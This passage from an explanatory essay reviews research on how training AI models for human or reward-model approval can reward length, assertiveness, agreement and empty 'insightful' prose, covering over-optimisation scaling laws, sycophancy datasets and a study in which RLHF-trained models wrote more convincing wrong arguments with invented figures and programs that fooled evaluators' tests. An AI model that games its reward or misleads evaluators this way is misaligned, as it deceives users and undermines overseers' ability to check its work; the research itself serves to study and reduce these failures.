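With $s = 3$ and $r = 0$, the winning draft has a rating of about 7.9, of which 7.1 is appeal and 0.8 is truth. Selecting for truth directly would give 2.5, so selecting by rating loses most of the possible gain in truth. The winner is still truer than the average draft.

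With $r = -0.5$, the winner's true value is −0.5, so selection has lowered it. This happens whenever $rs$ is below −1, because higher-rated drafts then tend to be less true. Since $r$ can't be lower than −1, appeal does harm only if it is negatively correlated with truth and varies more than truth does. Majka and El-Mhamdi call one case "benign" partly because they assume that the error varies less than the goal, which rules out a fall in true value. But if a model's drafts are all about equally true, $s$ could be large, and a slight negative correlation would be enough to cause a fall. With $s = 10$, truth falls once the correlation is below −0.1.

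The last column of the table suggests a way to test this. In this model, selection makes text less true only if raters prefer the less true of two drafts more than half the time. That is a strong claim about raters, and researchers could test it by showing them pairs of drafts that experts have already checked for accuracy.

The same condition appears in training, which adjusts a model instead of picking one draft. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result without assuming bell curves. If training is ideal and fairly light, a trait becomes more common when it has a positive covariance with the score among the original model's answers. In the model above, truth and rating have covariance $1 + rs$, so light training reduces truth in the same cases as picking the best draft. Heavier training gives more weight to a few answers with extremely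 high scores, which can reverse the direction of the change.

The theorem also supports an objection to the third premise, because training amplifies truth wherever true answers score higher. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user's mistake. When the researchers picked the best-scoring answer from larger sets, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

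The size of any change also depends on how varied the original answers are. If a model almost never agrees with a mistake, training has almost nothing to amplify. To apply this test to felt insight, researchers would need to label answers as empty or substantial, check which kind scores higher, and see whether training shifts the model as predicted.

### When appeal competes with truth

Qualities can compete because space is limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several qualities that draw on one limited resource but rewards only some of them. In its example, a system that recommends content is scored on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designer values the sum of the scores but rewards only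 advertising revenue and quality of engagement.

If the four qualities share the resource equally, each scores 5 and the total is 20. If the system maximises the two rewarded scores, each reaches about 7.1 and the other two drop to zero, assuming no score can be negative. The total is then about 14, so the result is worse overall even though both rewarded scores rose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimisation converges, all the unrewarded qualities end up at their minimum.

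A 300-word answer has a similar limit, because words used for a memorable analogy can't also be used to explain an exception to the claim. The comparison is imperfect, since most raters give accuracy at least some weight and a chatbot can often write more, though readers' patience is still limited.

Caveats can also make a sentence less striking. "This drug helps people sleep" has more impact than "In one small trial, this drug helped people sleep slightly longer", though the second may be more accurate. Reward models also seem to score direct answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that their accuracy in choosing correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

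People often feel they have learned most from a claim they didn't expect. Suppose an unexpected claim has a 10% chance of being true and an ordinary one has a 60% chance, and each then receives evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The chance of being true rises to 36% for the unexpected claim and 88% for the ordinary one. A rater who rewards surprise without asking for stronger evidence will therefore tend to reward false claims.

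Training a model to avoid surprise isn't a solution. In a passage quoted in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, Brian Nosek and colleagues note that scientists could make nearly all their findings replicable by studying only what they already understand well or have every reason to expect. They would then discover almost nothing. Similarly, the model might write "Most people enjoy some sort of music", which is true but hardly useful.

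In all three cases, how much truth and appeal compete depends on the writer as well as the subject. A writer with strong evidence for a surprising claim can have both. In the study of preprints, the correlation between complex writing and publication was positive for one group of papers and negative for the other. So a developer can't measure $r$ once and assume it will be the same for the next model.

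### Why quality can rise and then fall

In the selection model, expected truth changes in a straight line as the rating rises, so it either improves or worsens throughout. In experiments with reward models, quality has instead improved for a while and then declined, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised answers for a smaller model's score. That score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

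They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which records how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score for picking the best of $n$ answers followed

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and the gold score for reinforcement learning followed

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

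Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly the losses build up. In an invented example of the first formula, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000, the largest number in the study. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

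Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. Penalising the model for drifting from the original mostly had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

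The selection model shows that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). This happens when a measure that works for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and continues to do so after extra words have stopped helping.

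A rare trick can have the same effect. Suppose the rating of nearly every draft equals its true value, but one draft in a thousand uses a trick that earns it a rating of 6 when its true value is −1. Across all drafts, ratings and true values have a correlation of 0.98, so the rating looks excellent.

| Number of drafts | Chance that one uses the trick | Expected truth of the best-rated draft |
|---|---|---|
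| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −1.0 |

Someone who tested the rating on a few dozen drafts would probably never see the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a related point about worst cases. Even if a measure correlates with the goal at 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be unsafe. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

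These extreme errors matter most when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward without being any more useful than the original model. It only needs to give an answer with an enormous score very occasionally. Its other answers barely change, so the penalty for drift stays too small to prevent this.

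If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models on thousands of texts, some made of random tokens (the word fragments that models read) and some written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. The researchers therefore suspect that the decline in the earlier study came from errors that were related to true value, as when appeal competes with truth. They add that capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case.

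None of these curves directly measures the effect of felt insight on raters. The gold model stood in for human raters, so the decline shows a reward model's scores diverging from their judgements. The argument about empty text is mostly that raters themselves misjudge what is true. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out cases in which people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. If a text fooled the raters the gold model represented, its gold score would rise.

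### More recent measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. More optimisation helps until $K$ is about as large as $\ln M$. Beyond that point, developers need more comparisons, and these bring slowly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the value of the formula by only 1.4.

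Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using only noisy comparisons, much like picking the best-rated of 100 drafts. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. It fitted well, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model. The labels again came from a model, so the formula describes how well a reward model can learn its raters' preferences, not whether those preferences are sound.

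Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing, which has no answer key. They trained AI judges to compare stories, used the judges' choices to train story-writing models, and had a larger judge rate the results on an Elo scale. The rating of a model trained with one of these judges rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the version rated 803 would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one.

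Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak. A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be once a model is trained to score well with it. Reasoning may not be the cause of the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The ratings may not reflect literary quality either, because the larger judge learned from Reddit votes, which it matched 79% of the time. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

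### Whether anything corrects the result

The most obvious correction is to collect new ratings as the model changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who keeps updating the reward can avoid the losses a fixed reward produces. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, raises the gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so each extra round helps less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

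New ratings can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts what raters prefer. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favour jargon and vague statements more than people do, and more human judgments could reduce that excess. But new ratings can't correct a mistake that raters make in every round, such as taking a vague sentence for a deep one, because the new reward model will learn the same mistake from those ratings.

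Experience might correct the raters when they can see how the advice turned out. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out when they taste the food, and may stop trusting its source. But much of what people ask chatbots for, such as medical or legal advice, is what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that human experts in such markets regularly exploit what their customers don't know. Competition between AI companies may not help much if customers can't tell whose advice was better.

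Users should also find it easier to learn from experience which answers are false than which are empty. If a chatbot tells a business owner that cutting prices will double sales, the owner can try it and see. But no result would prove the advice to "strike the right balance" wrong, so users may keep rating empty answers highly long after they have learned to distrust false ones.

Developers could test whether people revise their judgements by asking them to rate the same answers immediately and again after using them. In the diary study, writers rated their "Aha!" ideas lower after six months than they had at first. If ratings of AI answers also fell, and fell most for the answers that had felt most insightful, the later ratings would be a better target for training. If people still admired empty answers after trying to use them, developers would need another way to detect them.

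## What human raters and reward models actually reward

The argument about empty text assumes that ratings depend partly on things other than truth. Researchers can test this before training a language model by looking at what the answers people chose have in common. Three studies from 2023 found that raters, or reward models trained on their choices, favoured answers that sounded confident, were long or agreed with the user. Newer work also finds that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, but that the preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than the early results suggested. None of these studies measured whether answers felt insightful, so the effect of that feeling on ratings has to be inferred from similar traits.

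### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave crowdworkers 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error. Another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The researchers estimated that, of the ten, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

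A second experiment suggests that raters often don't notice factual errors, though they might also not care much about them. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer in several styles, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and mark the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

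| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The sample had only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise in the researchers' rate from 20.3% to 24.6% is about two answers. The researchers also expected this result, which makes them imperfect judges. But crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers and at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Small errors of judgment are unlikely to explain that difference.

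Complex wording didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those written in technical language, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that raters mistake difficulty for authority.

Asking raters about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although its facts were no less true. A bad general impression seems to have affected their judgment of the details, and a good one could do the same.

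### How a slight preference for length grows

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more votes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, following instructions to make one better than the other. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and measured how closely its scores correlated with answer length.

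| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

In WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet length accounted for about half of the variation in the reward model's scores. The reward model learned little from most of the comparisons, perhaps because the reasons for people's preferences were subtle. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including the great majority of the wrong ones. Much of the bias therefore came from the reward model rather than the raters, and developers can reduce that part without finding better raters. When Singhal and colleagues added training pairs that matched a relevant answer with one written for a different question, the correlation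 between length and score in WebGPT fell to 0.35 and the reward model's accuracy rose slightly.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT questions, the model trained this way beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may favour long answers too. But they didn't judge on length alone, since the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer than those from the model trained on length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition, so the trained model had to reach the target by adding description.

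### Agreement with the user

Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF records which of two answers crowdworkers found more helpful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

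Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers when the other features were equal.

Sharma and colleagues then compared persuasive answers that agreed with a user's misconception against answers that corrected it, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

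The 95% probably overstates the preference for agreement. Another reward model had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They didn't hold these beliefs, so the agreeing answers can't have flattered them. When they chose wrongly, a well-written case for a false claim had persuaded them, which is closer to false insight than to flattery.

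A good answer will usually agree with a correct claim, so agreement isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI judge assess both whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers to their own questions and vote on them. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers. The last three columns show how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

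| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding comparisons where the two answers were equally agreeable, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest where agreement was warranted, such as for correct factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like being agreed with.

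The conclusion fits Community Alignment best and Chatbot Arena worst. Chatbot Arena's gap was 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships, where a good answer would push back. It was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions, as ordinary users do, so their votes may be the best guide to what users reward with a thumbs-up.

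These gaps don't isolate the effect of agreement, because the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more detailed. Even a small gap can matter, because training can amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general, even if its raters were always right. The reward models that learned to favour length went wrong in a similar way.

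### What people say they want

Contributors to PRISM, the collection that includes the question about South Africa's president, first said how much they valued several qualities in an AI's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 90 for being helpful and relevant, 89 for being factual and informative, and 70 for being creative and inspiring. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these scores with the ratings that 1,396 of the contributors later gave to 29,347 answers.

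Length, which wasn't in the survey, had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same question, an answer one standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points out of 100, after allowing for other features and for which model wrote it. Lists and headings were worth 1.9 points, relevance to the question 3.7, and cautious phrases almost nothing. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so the longer ones may well have contained more useful information. The association might be weaker for today's chatbots, whose answers are often much longer.

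People who said they valued a quality, such as informativeness, didn't clearly give higher ratings to answers that scored well on an automated measure of it. Some of these measures were crude, and the one for informativeness counted numbers and capitalised words. But people did give somewhat higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

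People may reward an impression of being informed, which length may help to create. Nobody in the study checked the answers for accuracy, so the results don't show how often the impression was right. People had some insight into their own tastes for concrete features such as length. Those who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones.

### Ratings that change from one day to the next

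Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a model that answered "Hello" by saying hello and offering to help. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave people no real basis for an opinion. In another dataset, an annotator rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One got 100 and the other 0, though the requests differed in little more than wording.

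In the harm ratings, inconsistent annotators rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful than consistent ones did. This difference didn't average out across raters as random inconsistency would, so removing the most inconsistent annotators changed many majority verdicts. It isn't known whether removing them would produce a better reward model, or whether people who rate insight inconsistently also tend to rate it higher.

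### Style on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena also uses its votes to rank models, with the same formula that turns choices into reward scores. If voters like long answers with tidy formatting, a model can rise in the ranking without knowing or reasoning any better. In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced a correction called style control. In the formula, it replaces the difference between the two models' scores with

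$$s_A - s_B + \beta x$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' corrected scores. The variable $x$ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's and how much more it uses headings, bold text and lists, and $\beta$ is the weight that voters give to these differences. In practice each feature has its own weight, and all the weights and scores are estimated together from the votes.

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B. Without correcting for style, the difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If A's longer and more heavily formatted answers add 0.5 to this difference, the corrected difference is −0.09. A would then rank below B, winning only about 48% of votes if their answers had the same style.

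When the site first applied the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest weight in the correction.

The correction has two weaknesses. If a longer answer won because it explained more, the correction takes away credit the model deserved. It also adjusts only for features a program can count. An assertive tone or a striking phrase leaves $x$ unchanged, so any votes it wins still count towards the model's score.

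### Poems and stories

Literary writing can't be checked against a correct answer, and part of its purpose is to be enjoyed. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) compared poems by ten well-known poets with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. The study used the first five poems the model produced for each poet, without picking the best, according to *GPT Poetry*. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations, according to Smithsonian Magazine. They were more likely to think that a human had written the AI poems than the real ones.

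In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including "profound" and "meaningful". A press release from Nature Asia reports that people who knew nothing about the poems' authorship rated the AI poems more favourably. People who believed that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings, whoever wrote them. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand, and that these readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. A poem by Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot may need several readings, and these readers rated ten poems in one sitting.

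Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) propose in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that LLM writing is kitsch, using three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch appeals to emotions that nearly everyone shares, presents its subject competently but conventionally, and adds little to what the audience already feels about it. The researchers tested this with ten very short stories that had won places in a competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a premise of about a sentence, then wrote a new story from that premise. In one human story, a drunk father shouts his daughter's name in a playground while other parents gather their children. The model's version ends with the father resolving that "maybe, just maybe," he could honour his daughter's memory by changing.

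The 101 readers didn't know who had written the stories. Overall, 67% of their votes for the more enjoyable story went to the AI version, and 59.5% of their votes for the kitschier story did too. The second figure depended heavily on what readers meant by kitsch:

| Reader's definition of kitsch | AI story judged kitschier |
|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 70.6% |
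| Bad art | 31.8% |
| Quirky or niche | 42.2% |

Only the first two definitions resemble Kulka's. Readers who defined kitsch as easy writing preferred the AI story 80% of the time when they found it the kitschier of the two, and 52% when they didn't. These readers seem to have enjoyed the qualities that made a story kitsch. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because a one-sentence premise leaves out most of what made the original story particular.

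Klinge and colleagues argue that training almost necessarily produces kitsch, because predicting the next word favours common phrasing and human ratings favour mass appeal. The recognisable style of AI writing seems to come more from the training that follows next-word prediction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how models continued the same openings before and after this later training. The AI detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the continuations written before it and 98.5% of those written after. Later training includes imitating model answers as well as learning from ratings, so this doesn't show which part is responsible, and a detector doesn't measure kitsch.

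Expert and lay readers can prefer different writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases. After the models were further trained on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions.

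Lay judges often explained their choices by saying that a text flowed or was easier to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, a character's inner life, or how an image served the whole. So changing the raters can reverse which text is preferred, and a different kind of training can produce text that experts prefer too. This doesn't fully answer Klinge and colleagues, who would say that a good imitation of a distinctive author still borrows that author's style.

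### Devices that suggest depth

The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses an attempt by two pseudonymous critics, Nostalgebraist and Coagulopath, to list the tricks that make AI prose seem literary. The tricks include joining something abstract to something physical, drawing on a few dozen stock images such as echoes, shadows and heartbeats, and constantly writing "not this but that". Nostalgebraist calls the flashiest of them "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg. The blog argues that a model under pressure to impress untrained raters learns whatever tricks are easy to produce and work on a quick reading.

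People can learn the same habits without AI. A Kenyan writer quoted in the blog learned to write for a national school exam. Pupils opened with a proverb and memorised lists of "wow words", because one composition could decide which school they went to next.

Here is an invented answer to someone who asked a chatbot how to be a better manager:

> Leadership isn't about having the answers. It's about holding the questions. Every team rests on a quiet architecture of trust, built from small promises and the silences between them. When it cracks, most managers reach for control. The wise ones reach for a mirror. Because in the end, people don't follow a plan. They follow a presence.

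| Words | Device | What a reader finds on a second look |
|---|---|---|
| "isn't about having the answers. It's about holding the questions" | Corrects a view that nobody expressed | The reverse sounds about as wise |
| "a quiet architecture of trust" | Joins an abstract noun to a physical one | Nobody could say what a loud one would be |
| "small promises and the silences between them" | Attaches a stock image to a real point | Keeping small promises is advice, but the silences add nothing |
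| "most managers", "the wise ones" | Invites the reader to join a superior group | The only sign of wisdom is doing what the passage recommends |
| "a mirror" | Uses a stock image in place of an instruction | It could mean admitting fault, asking for feedback or copying the staff |
| "Because in the end" | Announces a conclusion | Nothing before it is a reason for what follows |
| "a plan", "a presence" | Pairs words that sound alike | Staff follow plans every day, and "presence" could mean almost anything |

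The passage is easy to read and contains no hedges, but a manager could act only on the point about small promises. A plainer answer might be: "If you tell someone you'll reply by Friday, reply by Friday. People who have seen you break small promises are less likely to warn you about problems." This is duller, but someone could test it by counting how often staff report problems to managers who do and don't keep their word.

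All of these devices can carry meaning. When John F. Kennedy said "ask not what your country can do for you", he also rejected one thing in favour of another, but he was asking listeners for something fairly definite. Counting such phrases would therefore be a poor way to detect empty text. A reader has to restate each phrase plainly and see whether any meaning remains.

### Whether anyone has asked raters about insight

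Raters for the preference datasets described here were not asked whether an answer gave them an insight or seemed profound. HH-RLHF raters chose the more helpful answer, and Chatbot Arena voters chose the one they preferred. The closest question was in PRISM, where participants were asked whether an answer was "creative and inspiring". Chen and colleagues found that people were slightly more likely to say so when the answer they chose had more lists and headings than its rivals, and less likely when it contained refusal language. Porter and Machery asked people about profundity, but in an experiment on poems, not to collect training data.

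The claim that ratings reward text for feeling insightful is therefore inferred from evidence about related traits. Assertiveness is the most closely related, because it affects whether people notice that a text is false. Length and agreement are less closely related, since a reader can enjoy a long or agreeable answer without feeling that it has revealed anything. The results for poems and stories suggest that untrained readers like writing that is easy and emotionally direct, but liking a story is different from learning something from it.

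Developers could test whether ratings reward the feeling of insight by adding two questions to an ordinary comparison. After choosing an answer, raters would say whether it had taught them something important, then summarise what they had learned in one sentence. Experts could check whether those sentences were true and substantial. If answers that felt insightful kept winning even when the sentence was false or raters couldn't write one, the ratings would be rewarding the feeling.

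## What training on approval does to a model's truthfulness

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. If developers train a model on judgements like these, its errors may become harder to notice without becoming rarer. Researchers test this by comparing a model's answers before and after training. The best-known experiment found this effect, but flaws in its design made that result more likely. Other evidence comes from simulated shoppers, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, and conversations about politics. Training for approval can make a model less truthful when whoever gives the approval can't check its claims. There is much less evidence that it makes a model's text empty.

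### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. Each puzzle came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

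The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because student programmers in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

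New evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions in each setting, without knowing whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

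| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, and the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes became slightly less accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column compares the two versions of the model on the same questions, roughly 100 in each setting, all of which both versions got wrong.

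The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why evaluators did worse. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes about the trained model than about the original.

In the reading task, the original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or relied on irrelevant evidence. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and used evidence that looked stronger, some of it invented. One argument about open-access journals included made-up figures on the economic benefits. The evaluator agreed with the wrong answer and gave those figures as a reason.

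After training, the model's programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that show how a program works, so students relied more on running tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its evaluator found the mistake because the layout was clear. People seem to have approved the trained model's programs because the errors were harder to find, not because the programs were easier to read.

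Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less. On the reading task, their arguments were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed reward, more than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more persuasive.

### What the reward model could not see

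*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the experiment's code and identifies two serious problems with the reading task. First, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it.

Second, the code cut each passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to its first 482 before passing it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the two versions, and it classified about 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The model could therefore usually only guess, and its reward depended on how well it defended the guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever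 the question.

They then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering, and the reward model's instructions distinguished genuine quotations from invented ones. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

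In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original version. The change of model or instructions must also have mattered, but the researchers didn't have enough computing time to find out which.

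The corrected experiment also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. It shows that training on approval can improve accuracy when the reward model has the evidence. But the model is still wrong 28% of the time, and the experiment doesn't show whether those wrong answers are more convincing than they were before training.

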